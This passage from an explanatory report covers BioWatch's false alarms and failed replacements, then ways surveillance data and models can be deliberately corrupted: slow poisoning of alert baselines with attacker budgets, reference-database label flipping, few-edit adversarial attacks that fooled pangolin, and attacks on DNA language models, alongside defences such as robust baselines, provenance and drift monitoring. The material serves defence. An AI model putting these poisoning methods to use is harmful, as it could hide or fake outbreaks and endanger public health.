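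The distinction between the second and third rows also depends on taxonomy. Scientists have debated whether *Francisella novicida*, which mainly infects people with weakened immune systems, is a separate species or a subspecies of *F. tularensis*. If it is a subspecies, a test that detects it has detected *F. tularensis*, at least in name. That classification would not help an official decide whether to hand out antibiotics.

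Much of the disagreement is about what should follow an alert. Dunbar and colleagues, a group that included past and present DHS programme managers, distinguish two uses of air monitoring. In "detect-to-warn", officials tell doctors to look out for a particular disease, and the first diagnoses confirm or refute the alert. Some false alarms are acceptable because this response is cheap. In "detect-to-treat", officials give medicine to a large population before anyone falls ill. False alarms are unacceptable in this case because some people would suffer side effects and a few might die.

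Before mass treatment, Dunbar and colleagues would require positive results from more than one location, proof that the organism is neither a close relative of the threat agent nor naturally present, evidence that it is alive, and an estimate of the exposed area. A BAR can come from a single collector. PCR also detects DNA from dead bacteria, and many cells dry out during 24 hours on a filter, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether they were alive when they arrived. BioWatch is therefore suitable at best for warning, and Dunbar and colleagues found that it lacked the supporting data to give public health officials much confidence even in its warnings.

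### Alerts at major events

BioWatch raised a false alarm around the 2004 Super Bowl in Houston. Another, in Washington in 2005, led officials to consider closing the National Mall. Others came during the National League baseball playoffs in 2006 and the Democratic National Convention in Denver in 2008. The Los Angeles Times reported that public health authorities disregarded the alert in all four cases, sometimes after debating it for hours.

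The officials were right each time, but this is weak evidence that they could tell a false alarm from a real one. Someone who ignored every BioWatch alert would also have been right 149 times out of 149. The committees are useful only if they would recognise a real attack, and there has never been one to test them. The four decisions do show that officials treated a BAR as one piece of evidence rather than proof, as DHS tells them to. They don't show how repeated false alarms later affected officials' trust.

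### What nobody knew about sensitivity

GAO's main criticism in 2015 was that DHS did not know how well BioWatch could detect an attack. DHS had deployed the first collectors within 80 days of President Bush's announcement in January 2003, and the National Academies later found that DHS had not tested the technology enough beforehand. Twelve years later, DHS officials told GAO that the system could detect a catastrophic attack, which they defined as one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But they had not worked out how well the collectors and laboratories would need to perform to do this.

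DHS had evidence from equipment tests and from computer models of attacks on cities, but it had never combined the two to assess the whole system against the 10,000-casualty goal. The four key equipment tests either took place in sealed chambers or used simulants, which are harmless or killed organisms that stand in for threat agents. Live agents cannot be released over a city for a test, and in 2015 no chamber could accommodate a full test with them, although one was under construction in Utah. Chamber tests also leave out many outdoor conditions, such as smoke, dust and changing winds.

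Jim Crumpacker of DHS replied that uncertainty is inherent in any complex technical system and that no other system was designed to detect an airborne release before people fell ill. Both points are reasonable, but GAO had asked DHS only to measure the uncertainty. Without an estimate of sensitivity, nobody can judge whether the protection justified 149 false alarms, or how much the stricter cut-off reduced that protection. GAO recommended that DHS resolve these questions before upgrading the system, but eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

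### Generation 3

DHS had wanted a faster replacement from the start. In 2003 it began work on Generation 3, a "laboratory in a box" that would collect air, run PCR every four to six hours and send the results to officials automatically. DHS hoped to cut detection time to six hours or less and save the cost of daily trips to collect filters.

More frequent testing would also have allowed more false alarms. A machine that tests every four to six hours runs four to six tests a day instead of one. If each test had the same chance of a false alarm as a BioWatch filter did before 2013, the same number of machines would have produced roughly 60 to 90 false alarms a year instead of about 15. The real increase might have been smaller, because each sample would have contained less air, but GAO listed false positives among the main challenges for any automatic system.

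Five companies responded to DHS's request for proposals, and DHS awarded contracts to two. It tested their machines from May 2010 to June 2011, but one failed to meet requirements during a test and did not complete the rest. According to DomPrep, the estimated lifetime cost of Generation 3 rose from $2.1 billion in 2009 to $5.8 billion in 2011. GAO found in 2012 that DHS had approved the purchase without properly comparing alternatives. DHS then commissioned that comparison, concluded that the benefits did not justify the cost, and cancelled Generation 3 in April 2014.

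### BD21 and anomaly detection

The Biodetection Technology Enhancement programme next tried adding sensors to the existing collectors. The sensors shine ultraviolet light on particles in the air and measure the light that comes back, because biological particles glow at certain wavelengths. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can glow in the same range as a threat agent. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reports that the resulting false alarms contributed to the programme's cancellation in September 2018.

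In 2019, DHS began a full replacement for BioWatch, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21). DHS planned to use the same kind of sensors, but a sensor would no longer raise an alert by itself. A machine-learning algorithm would combine readings from biological and weather sensors, learn what is normal for the air at each location and flag unusual changes. A human analyst would investigate these changes, first responders would test a sample on the spot, and a laboratory would confirm the result with PCR.

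DHS collected background data outdoors in 12 jurisdictions in 2019 to train the algorithm. Developers then added simulated attacks to some of the data, much as Craig and colleagues did with outbreaks, and set part of the data aside for testing. This gives them labelled examples of events that have never happened, but the algorithm learns to recognise what the developers think an attack would look like.

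DHS was interested in machine learning partly because an algorithm can adapt as the air changes. This would help with pollen seasons and changes in weather, but like any adaptive baseline, the algorithm could also come to treat a slow, harmful change as normal. The plan also called for using analysts' decisions as new training data. An analyst who wrongly dismissed an alert would train the system to dismiss similar ones.

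GAO found that nobody had ever developed or used such an algorithm to detect biological agents in a civilian city, and that it was too early to tell whether it would reduce false alarms. The developers had a limited prototype trained on outdoor data but had not yet collected indoor training data, even though the air inside a station can be very different from the air in a street. DHS also had not planned how to test the network that would link the sensors to a command centre.

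An independent study for DHS by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that every version of BD21 it considered would repay its cost, but all its results assumed that the algorithm would work. It also warned that if collectors ran only when the algorithm raised an alert, there might be more false alerts than local authorities would accept. Outdoors, a version of BD21 could match BioWatch's probability of detection only if the collectors ran continuously, as they already do.

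BD21 also had a sensitivity problem, which an algorithm that suppresses false alarms cannot fix because it cannot recover a signal the sensor never picked up. HSToday reports that a House committee called in 2019 for DHS to shut the programme down, citing tests in which the technology it was to use detected simulated viral agents in only 8 of 168 attempts, or about 5%.

BD21 never reached deployment. DHS was due to decide in April 2021 whether to move it into development, but put the decision off until October and then postponed it again. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department's under secretary for management paused the programme pending an assessment of its capabilities. Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends* reports that a bipartisan commission judged BioWatch a failure and its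 replacements, including BD21, failed or failing. DHS doesn't seem to have announced a formal cancellation. In describing the situation as of March 2024, GAO still listed BD21 among the department's efforts and noted that DHS had not shown that it was assessing the technology's readiness before making major decisions.

### The position in late 2026

BioWatch has outlasted all three attempts to upgrade or replace it. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, published in January 2026, reports that BioWatch ran around the clock in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025. DHS calls it the only civilian system in the US that can give early warning of a biological attack, and cites unnamed studies showing that early warning and a rapid response would save lives. That may well be true when a system detects the attack, but it does not establish how often BioWatch would detect one, which was GAO's question.

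In May 2026, DHS published a request for information on how AI could improve biosurveillance and anomaly detection. According to FedScoop's *DHS seeks information on AI-powered biosurveillance*, DHS asked about autonomous biological monitoring and ways to combine data from transport, borders, supply chains and agriculture. More sources could help analysts check an alert from an air sensor, but each source that can raise its own alerts also adds false alarms.

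In September, Julie Brewer, a senior official in the department's Science and Technology Directorate, promised "large investments" in biosurveillance but did not say how much. FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) reports that the directorate intends to hire staff and may add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. The directorate's prize contest for detection algorithms had eight finalists by mid-November, according to Newsroom America (2026).

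These plans partly follow what Dunbar and colleagues recommended in 2018. Their panel of 39 experts wanted DHS to stop city-wide outdoor monitoring, which cost about $400 a day per collector, and focus on indoor spaces first and special events second. They also wanted a real-time sensor that would pick out occasional samples for more accurate tests. BD21 failed to deliver a similar system. No state officials who use BioWatch took part in the panel.

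DHS is already testing equipment indoors. Brewer said boxes in the New York subway typically hold about 16 detection technologies that DHS is evaluating with state and local teams. Unlike the sealed chambers, a working station exposes the sensors to real dust and crowds, so tests there can measure false alarms under realistic conditions. Measuring sensitivity there will still require simulants.

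## Deliberate manipulation of surveillance data

The failures described so far were unintentional, but someone who wanted to mislead a health department could exploit the same weaknesses, because a model that learns from new data cannot distinguish falsified records from genuine ones. Little research has been published on this danger. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on medical AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found only one attack on a machine-learning model for epidemiology. It targeted pangolin, the program that assigns coronavirus genomes to lineages. Much of the other evidence comes from network security and clinical genetics, and only part of it applies to surveillance.

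### Who might tamper, and what for

Someone may tamper with surveillance data to hide an outbreak, so that officials respond late. This can only delay detection, because sick people keep arriving at hospitals, but a few days matter a great deal in an epidemic. Others may invent an outbreak, perhaps to cause panic or damage a region's trade. Investigators can expose the deception when they look for patients and find none, but by then the false alarm may have closed a market or emptied a stadium.

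A third aim is to discredit the system by causing so many false alarms that staff stop trusting it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe attackers who send a detector large amounts of nonsense until its operator turns it off. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, similarly found that an attacker who controlled 1% of a spam filter's 10,000 training emails could make it classify so much legitimate mail as spam that it became unusable.

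Chang and colleagues list the people who might attack medical AI. Patients can give false information, either to avoid the stigma of a disease or to move up a waiting list. Health workers can alter records for money. The US Department of Justice charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over frauds that caused $1.6 billion in losses. Outside criminals can break into old, unpatched hospital computers and block or change data. False diagnosis codes entered to defraud insurers could also distort outbreak counts, because syndromic surveillance uses the same codes.

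The list was made for hospital AI, so it leaves out people with a stake in surveillance data specifically, such as an official who fears that news of an outbreak will ruin the tourist season, or an attacker who wants to delay the response to a biological release.

An attacker who can add training data can poison a model, while one who can only change a record on its way to the model is limited to input manipulation. Neither needs inside knowledge of the algorithm. Kloft and Laskov follow a standard rule of computer security and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. This is realistic for surveillance because CDC's alerting formulas and pangolin's design are both public.

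| Entry point | Who can reach it | What tampering could do | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported counts | Hospital staff, reporting officials, survey respondents, intruders | Change today's count and later baselines | Authenticated submission, robust baselines, limits on each source, comparison with other data |
| Reference databases | People who submit sequences or edit labels | Mislead every classifier that uses the database | Records of origin, a history of edits, checks against related organisms |
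| Model inputs | People who handle a record or file before classification | Give one patient or sample the wrong label | Phylogenetic placement, repeat sequencing, certified robustness |
| Public text | Anyone who can publish online | Create a false lead or bury a real one | Tracing reports to their origin, human verification |

### Slow poisoning of a baseline

A false count does damage on the day it arrives, and may do more later as part of the baseline. Kloft and Laskov worked out how much false data it takes to mislead a detector that keeps updating its baseline. Their detector averages past data and flags any new item that lies more than a fixed distance from the average. C2 similarly compares a single number with an average, but its distance changes with the standard deviation.

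Suppose the detector remembers n items. In the simplest version, each new item has a weight of 1/n, so an accepted item can move the average by at most r/n. Moving it by D times r therefore takes at least D × n false items. If the detector never forgets anything, each new item has a smaller weight than the one before, and i false items can move the average by at most about

r × ln(1 + i/n)

To move the average of a detector that keeps all its data by D times r, an attacker needs about (e^D − 1) × n false items, where n is the number of items already in memory. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is about 19,000 false items, compared with 3,000 for a detector with a fixed window. With D = 5, the numbers are 147,000 and 5,000.

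A long memory is therefore a strong defence, but it also slows the adjustment to harmless changes, as it does with ordinary drift.

Kloft and Laskov found that limiting the attacker's share of incoming data is a better defence. Legitimate records then keep pulling the average back towards its true level, which limits the attack's effect however long it lasts. They tested this on real web traffic with 20 kinds of malicious request. An attacker with full control of the incoming data never had to replace more than 35% of the original training data. When legitimate traffic was also arriving, the attacker needed to control between about 5% and 15% of the incoming data, depending on the request. For one request, the theoretical limit was 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

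Controlling 15% of the traffic to a busy website is expensive. In a small county, however, a single hospital may well supply more than 15% of all emergency visits, so this expense doesn't automatically protect surveillance data. A department could cap the weight of each hospital in the baseline and in the daily total, but a real outbreak often begins at one hospital, and a cap would make it harder to detect. Following each hospital separately would solve that but cause more false alarms.

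Nelson studied gradual poisoning, known as a "boiling frog" attack, on a detector of unusual network traffic. Faster poisoning made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while slower poisoning took longer and was harder to notice. He also tested Antidote, a detector whose estimate of normal traffic is less affected by extreme values. The two detectors performed about equally well on clean data. Nelson found that the ordinary detector became much worse when the attacker added 10% to the traffic on the targeted route, while Antidote was only slightly affected. This is encouraging for health departments because it suggests that a detector can be made robust without losing much accuracy in normal times.

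Kloft and Laskov also propose a safeguard that needs no new statistical methods. The operator holds new data back, for example for 24 hours, before updating the model, and stops the updates if false alarms become unusually common. In their tests, the normal false-alarm rate was 0.1%, and 0.5% was a workable threshold for stopping. This would be harder for a health department to apply because it often takes days to learn whether an alert was false.

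### A baseline that resists bad days

Suppose a county's 28-day baseline has a mean of 20 visits and a standard deviation of 5. The alert threshold, three standard deviations above the mean, is 35. Now suppose three of the 28 counts are wrongly recorded as 60, because someone sent false records or a computer sent the real ones three times.

The mean rises to (25 × 20 + 3 × 60) / 28 = 24.3. The standard deviation rises much more, to about 13.5, because the three values are far from the rest. The new threshold is 24.3 + 3 × 13.5, or about 65. A day with 50 visits would clearly have triggered an alert before, but now it doesn't.

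A robust baseline uses the median, the middle value when the counts are in order. It measures spread as the median distance of the counts from that value, multiplied by 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation if the counts follow a bell curve. The three bad values move the median only from 20 to about 20.8, and the spread from 5 to about 5.8. The threshold becomes 20.8 + 3 × 5.8, or about 38, so 50 visits still raise an alert. Bad values of 6,000 instead of 60 would give the same threshold, because the median depends on their rank and not their size.

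Values that are too low can also hide an outbreak by raising the alarm threshold. If a broken connection causes three days of counts to be recorded as zeros, the mean falls to 17.9 but the standard deviation rises to 7.9, so the ordinary threshold goes up from 35 to about 41. The median-based threshold is about 37. Marking those days as missing would be better still.

The median also has limits. With seven bad values of 60, the robust threshold is about 46, and once more than half of the days are bad, the median offers no protection. It does little against a small false increase that continues for weeks, and it adapts more slowly to genuine changes. For a rare syndrome with no visits on most days, the median distance is zero, so the software needs a minimum value, as C2 does.

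In this example, a department could also have caught the problem earlier, because each count of 60 was far above the original threshold of 35 and would have raised an alert when it arrived. A department can keep such counts out of the baseline until someone has investigated them, which requires only discipline.

### Checking who sent the data, and whether it is true

Authenticated submission means that the receiving system can verify who sent a record and that nobody changed it on the way. A hospital can make this possible by adding a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature stops an outsider from posing as the hospital, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or an intruder inside the hospital's computers, because their false records carry a valid signature too.

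The content therefore needs its own check, and the best one is usually a comparison with data the same person could not have changed. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) explores this for surveys about masks and vaccination. Many people misreport both without intending to sabotage public health. In a Kenyan study cited in the paper, 12% of people said they didn't wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% didn't. False reports of vaccination are less common, at roughly 5% to 15%.

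Su and colleagues treat survey reporting as a game between the public, who may gain by lying, and a health authority that knows this. The authority compares the survey answers with hospital admissions, and gives the answers less weight if they imply few infections while admissions are rising.

The simulations followed 10,000 people for 26 weeks. When few people were protected at the start and every respondent told the truth, the authority brought the epidemic under control in week 17, meaning that each infected person infected fewer than one other on average. Control took until week 24 when some people lied, and the authority never achieved it when everyone with something to hide lied. According to the paper's abstract, control is possible even with pervasive dishonesty, but in these simulations that was true only when more people were vaccinated and masked from the beginning.

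The researchers tested their comparison method on real American vaccination and hospital figures, to which they added artificial misreporting. Compared with the best alternative, the method reduced the error in estimated vaccination by 72% when misreporting depended on people's risk, by 34% when it was persistent, and by 21% when it was coordinated. When errors were random, the method did about as well as simpler ones. Methods that treated the reports as accurate did better when the bias changed gradually over time, which matters because gradual change is normal in surveillance.

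The method also treats hospital admissions as the truth and assumes they are a fixed share of infections. A milder variant would break that assumption, as would the kind of fear that kept people away from hospitals in 2020. Corroboration is less reliable when the second source is unstable or depends on the first.

### Poisoning a reference database

False sequence records can do more widespread damage than false counts, because laboratories worldwide use the same few databases. Dumitras and Pop distinguish two kinds of poisoning. In label flipping, the attacker changes the label of a training example, such as an organism's family or antibiotic resistance. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct and changes the examples themselves or their order. Clean-label poisoning is harder to find, because a curator who checks every label will find nothing wrong.

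Dumitras and Pop's examples are the misclassified gut bacterium and the *Mycoplasma* DNA in human genomes described earlier, both of which were accidents. They are good evidence that a wrong record can spread and mislead people for years, but they don't show how easily someone could produce a particular wrong result on purpose. Dumitras and Pop call the threat "not hypothetical", which is true of the damage, but deliberate attacks remain unproven.

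Chang and colleagues point out that data on population health are often very unbalanced, so a few malicious examples can have a disproportionate effect on the rarest classes. Threat agents tend to be among these classes, with far fewer reference genomes than common bacteria. Curators should therefore inspect the records of rare, dangerous organisms most closely, although the fewest people know how to judge them.

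Provenance, the documented history of a record, is the basic defence against manipulation. A useful history shows which laboratory collected the sample, when and where, how it sequenced the DNA, and who has edited the label since. Many biodefence records lack even the source, so a curator can't ask the laboratory to repeat the test. A history of edits also makes it easier to correct a label, because other databases copy labels and someone has to find all the copies.

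Copying between databases also makes their agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct. If three databases give an organism the same label, they provide independent evidence only if each reached it separately. A better test is to compare the sequence with those of its supposed relatives, since a bacterium filed in the wrong class will resemble the members of some other class more closely. This works against flipped labels but is less useful against contamination, where most of the sequence does belong to the labelled organism.

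### The attack on pangolin

Meiseles, Motro and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of pangolin SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignment to adversarial attack*, tested whether small changes to genome files could make pangolin assign a different lineage. Public health agencies relied on the tool, and by 2021 users had submitted nearly two million genomes to its web version, according to O'Toole and colleagues. When pangolin used its machine-learning model, pangoLEARN, the attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time for lineages that were not officially "variants of concern". It often took only two or three changes in a genome of about 30,000 letters. Meiseles and colleagues warn that someone could use such changes to fake or mask an outbreak.

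The attack almost never worked against variants of concern, because Pangolin assigned those using UShER, which places a genome on the virus's family tree, and Scorpio's fixed rules. But a new variant has no official status in its first weeks, when early warning is most valuable.

Pangolin's switch in 2022 to tree placement with UShER as its default should also help against deliberate manipulation. Placement uses all of a genome's mutations together, so it weighs a few altered letters against all the unaltered ones. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers designed their attack around pangoLEARN. That attack failed against UShER, but one designed for UShER might succeed.

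Tree placement protects the label but does not expose the tampering, because two or three extra mutations are unremarkable in a coronavirus genome. To detect the change, a laboratory would have to compare the file with the original reads from the sequencing machine or sequence the sample again.

### Random errors are a different test

Some studies call their tests adversarial even though nobody deliberately chose the changes to the data. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Robustness in Covid-19 Genome Sequence Classification* (2022), Ali, Zelikovskiy and colleagues took 8,220 coronavirus genomes from 41 lineages, simulated the errors that two kinds of sequencing machine make, and compared several classifiers.

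| Test genomes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without added errors | 87% |
| Errors typical of Illumina machines | 73% |
| Errors typical of PacBio machines | 30% |

A program that always named the most common lineage, which makes up 28% of the data, would do nearly as well as the last figure. The classifier that did best on clean genomes fell from 87% to 1%, even though the classifiers had trained on clean versions of the same genomes that they later saw with errors.

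These results don't carry over to pangolin and are best read as a warning about one family of classifiers and poor data. Ali and colleagues' most accurate method reduced each genome to 64 counts, one for each three-letter combination, and so discarded the positions of the mutations. They also simulated few reads per genome, which leaves more errors in the result than a laboratory would normally accept.

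Random errors also affect Pangolin, though less severely. *SUP*, a paper on uncertainty in genome sequences, repeatedly drew plausible versions of a genome from its raw data and ran each through an early version of pangoLEARN. It concluded that the tool was overconfident because it ignored uncertainty about individual letters in the genome. A laboratory can check a lineage label the same way. If plausible versions of one genome receive different lineages, the label deserves little trust, whatever the cause.

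However, random tests can't measure security. When O'Toole and colleagues changed letters at random, the great majority of pangoLEARN's correct answers came from genomes with up to about 350 changes. Meiseles and colleagues often needed only two or three deliberate changes to make a model fail. A model can therefore withstand many accidental errors and still fail against a few deliberate ones, and a developer who reports only the results of random tests will give users a false sense of safety.

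### DNA language models

Newer classifiers often build on DNA language models, large neural networks that learn patterns in genetic sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested three of them, DNABERT2, GROVER and the Nucleotide Transformer, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models*. The tasks were to sort antibiotic-resistance genes by drug and to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. Of the two, only resistance genes are a target of surveillance.

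Deliberate changes to DNA sequences reduced the accuracy of all three models, with the largest drop in DNABERT2. The most damaging changes were also the most likely to alter what the DNA does. Changes designed to keep its biological meaning did less harm. This is mildly reassuring, because a model may be right to change its answer when a sequence no longer works as a resistance gene. Yoo and colleagues judged by computer whether a sequence had kept its biological meaning, and did no laboratory experiments.

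They also tried adversarial training, in which developers include correctly labelled altered sequences among the training examples. Accuracy then fell more slowly under attack, but two of the three models were less accurate on unaltered sequences than they had been without this training. The abstract reports improved accuracy but omits this loss.

In *SafeGenes*, Zhan and Moore (2025) tested an attack on models that predict whether a mutation in a human gene causes disease. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a harmful mutation higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For mutations linked to heart-muscle disease, the attack reduced the AUC from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another. For heart-rhythm disorders, the AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.78.

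This experiment is weak evidence about surveillance, partly because of its subject matter. Another reason is that Zhan and Moore altered the numbers that represent a sequence inside the model, and the altered numbers need not correspond to any real sequence. Someone with enough access to a health department's computer to do this could simply change the result. The experiment is more useful to developers, who can use it to find out how close their models are to giving a different output.

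Misspelt words can have a similar effect on models that process medical notes. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which small typing errors reduced the accuracy of a system that assigns diagnosis codes. Such errors look natural because staff write notes in a hurry. Correcting the spelling before classification, as ESSENCE partly does, removes some of the deliberate errors along with the accidental ones.

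### Files and living organisms

The researchers in the pangolin study edited text files. They did not make a virus, and the results are not evidence that a virus with those changes would survive or spread. This matters for judging the threat because anyone with access to a file can edit it, while changing an organism takes a laboratory and skill and may well fail.

An edited sequence file and a real change in the organism leave different evidence. If someone edits a file, the patient's sample is unchanged, so a second laboratory that sequences it will get the true genome, and samples from other patients in the same outbreak will show it too. A real change would appear in every sample. The classifier might give the new variant the wrong name, but the health department would have accurate data and could correct the name later. Keeping samples and sending a random few to a second laboratory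 therefore defends well against altered files, but it does not help when the model fails to recognise a real organism. For that, laboratories need an "unknown" category and someone who reviews the sequences assigned to it.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Most defences have been shown to work only against the attacks that people have tried on them. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers defeated six of nine defences accepted for a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 before the conference took place. Certified robustness aims to avoid this cycle of new defences and new attacks by giving a mathematical guarantee that no set of changes up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer.

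Huang and colleagues obtain the guarantee by making many copies of a sequence, deleting elements at random from each copy, classifying them all and taking a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a few edits to the original can't reverse it, because most copies will have lost the edited places anyway. The number of edits that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1 + ν − μ) / log(p), rounded down

where p is the share of elements deleted, μ is the share of the vote for the winning label, and ν is the share that it needs, usually one half. If the method deletes 99.5% of the elements and 99% of the copies agree, r is 134.

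In tests on computer programs that might contain malware, the method classified 91% of the files correctly, with a guarantee that no 128 edits would change the answer. It needed about a thousand classifications per file, while trying every possible edit would have taken more than 10^308. The guarantee is statistical because it rests on a sample of copies, but the chance of error can be made very small.

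This method would be a poor fit for lineages. Under the formula, guaranteeing a label against any three edits, with 99% of copies in agreement, requires deleting about 80% of the letters. The classifier would then have to distinguish closely related lineages using only a fifth of the genome, when they may differ at only a few positions. In some cases three changes do make a different lineage, and the label should change. Certificates make more sense for coarser questions, such as whether a long sequence comes from a coronavirus or an influenza virus, though this is a guess because Huang and colleagues tested no genomes.

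### Public text

Event-based surveillance is the easiest entry point for manipulation, since anyone can publish a rumour, but it also has the least direct evidence of manipulation. Chang and colleagues note that systems such as HealthMap compile web texts for signs of outbreaks, and that corrupted input could have immediate public consequences, but they cite no attack of this kind. In the closest experiment they survey, programs that extract drug interactions from scientific papers performed worse when given articles from predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee.

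Su and colleagues found that a few items accounted for most of the spread in two collections of COVID-19 misinformation. On a scale from 0, where every false item spreads equally, to 1, where a single item gets all the attention, the collections scored 0.84 and 0.78. A surveillance system that counts each repost as a separate report would therefore count one popular rumour hundreds of times, so it should group copies together and count the original sources.

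Warning readers to be careful seems to achieve little. In a randomised experiment that Su and colleagues analysed, a reminder to think about accuracy improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysts who check a rumour with a local hospital have a much better chance of telling whether it is true, provided they aren't already overloaded with other alerts.

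### Has anyone done it?

It is an open question whether anyone has deliberately corrupted a working biosurveillance system. The one epidemiological attack in Chang and colleagues' survey was a research experiment, and the cases that Dumitras and Pop describe were accidents. Some of the false answers in the Kenyan survey were surely deliberate, but people who exaggerated their mask-wearing were not trying to disrupt outbreak detection.

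The lack of a confirmed case offers little reassurance, because an attack might well go undetected or unreported. An attack that hides an outbreak produces no alert for anyone to investigate. A false record usually has an innocent explanation, such as a duplicate message or a contaminated sample, so staff who find one will normally correct it without investigating further. Dumitras and Pop say that nobody knows whether databases would detect intentionally altered sequences at submission. An institution that discovered an attack might also prefer to keep it quiet.

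Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an attack has happened, and that an attack would have a 5% chance of becoming public. If we hear of no attack, our estimate should fall only to about 19%. If an attack had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would lower our estimate to about 2%.

Doubt about whether attackers will appear weakens the case for some defences more than others. Robust baselines, records of origin and repeat sequencing also catch accidental errors, which are common, so a health department has reason to adopt them even if no attacker appears. Certified robustness is harder to justify without an attacker, because it guards against worst-case changes that rarely happen by chance.

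## Monitoring and updating a model in use

Robust baselines and records of origin limit the damage from bad data, but they don't show whether a health department's model has become less accurate. The obvious check is to compare the model's results with what happened, but this requires labels (confirmed answers), which often arrive late. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), banks can assume after several days that they know which card payments were fraudulent, while outcomes in clinical prediction may take years. In biosurveillance, a laboratory may confirm one patient's influenza within days, but an outbreak can take weeks to establish, and BioWatch has no data from a real attack.

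Operators therefore test the data going into the model and the results coming out, and measure accuracy directly when labels arrive.

### Tests that need no labels

An input test compares recent records with those the model learned from. In the United States in April 2020, the share of visits by children aged ten or under fell from 12% to 6%. In samples of 1,000 visits from each period, a gap that size is 4.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is almost certainly real. In samples of 50, it is about the size of its standard error and could easily be due to chance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which tested three methods on X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, also found that detection depended heavily on sample size.

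Input tests can miss a model's failure because they examine the mix of records, P(x), and not what each record implies about the outcome, P(y|x). Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built a simulation from survey data on mental health in the technology industry and gradually altered the relationships between the variables. Their classifier's positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while the input monitors gave no reliable signal. False alarms are also common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that input tests may detect shifts that do not affect a model's overall performance.

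Output tests use the model's answers. One method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model labels 100 visits as influenza with 80% confidence in each, the method estimates that 80 of the labels are right. If a new virus causes the same symptoms and only 30 of the 100 patients have influenza, the model may still be 80% confident. The estimated positive predictive value (PPV) then stays at 80% when the true figure is 30%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates typically overstate performance when the relationship between records and labels changes.

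Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models to detect failures. They train a main model and a range of plausible alternatives. On samples of familiar data, they record how often the alternative that differs most from the main model disagrees with it. They flag a new sample if its disagreement rate is higher than in, for example, 95% of the familiar samples.

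They tried this on hospital records, with a model that predicted death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 stayed accurate in later years, and the test rarely flagged a problem. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, accuracy fell and the test detected the decline. The test was less dependable with small samples. With 50 patients from a heart-disease dataset, it detected a known decline 69% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between runs. Alternative models trained on the same old data might also give the same outdated answer, so the test could still miss a virus that looks like influenza.

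### A cumulative-sum test on late labels

Once labels arrive, a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test can detect a small, lasting decline in accuracy. It adds up the excess errors from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the number of errors in week t, μ is the normal number, and k is an allowance for chance variation. The sum S starts at zero and never falls below it, so a run of good weeks can't cancel out a later decline. The department investigates when S exceeds a threshold h.

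Suppose an epidemiologist reads 100 randomly chosen visit records every week and finds that the classifier normally puts 10 in the wrong syndrome, with a standard deviation of 3. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k (1.5) and four standard deviations for h (12). Each week therefore adds the number of errors minus 11.5 to the running total.

| Week | Errors | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
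| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 14 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 15 | 15.0 |

The sum passes 12 in week 7, although no single week comes near 19 errors, which is three standard deviations above normal. If errors follow a bell curve, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 340 weeks and take about eight weeks to detect a lasting rise from 10 errors a week to 13. A rule that compared each week separately with the threshold of 19 would take about 44 weeks to detect the same rise, but would raise about half as many false alarms.

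If the labels are four weeks late, the test result will be too. The sample also has to include visits that raised no alert. Staff who check only alerts can measure PPV, but they won't find the cases the model missed. Even a random sample is of little use for rare diseases, because 100 records will usually contain no case of a disease that affects one visit in 1,000.

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital's blood-culture tool for a year from October 2021. The tool's AUC averaged 0.78, within the range of earlier tests. None of the three performance measures crossed its control limits, even though the patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the tool's training data. A test of the input data might well have flagged those patients as a serious change.

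### Why a drift test cannot identify the cause

When respiratory visits rise from 40 a day to 60, as in the earlier example, a drift test gives the same result whether the cause is a new hospital, an outbreak or false records. A more sensitive test would only detect the change sooner. Staff need evidence from outside the series to find the cause.

| Evidence | Harmless change | Outbreak | Tampering |
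|---|---|---|---|
| Record of system changes | A new hospital or code on that date | Usually no matching change | Usually no matching change |
| Counts by hospital | The rise comes from the hospital that changed | Several hospitals may rise | The rise may come from one sender or account |
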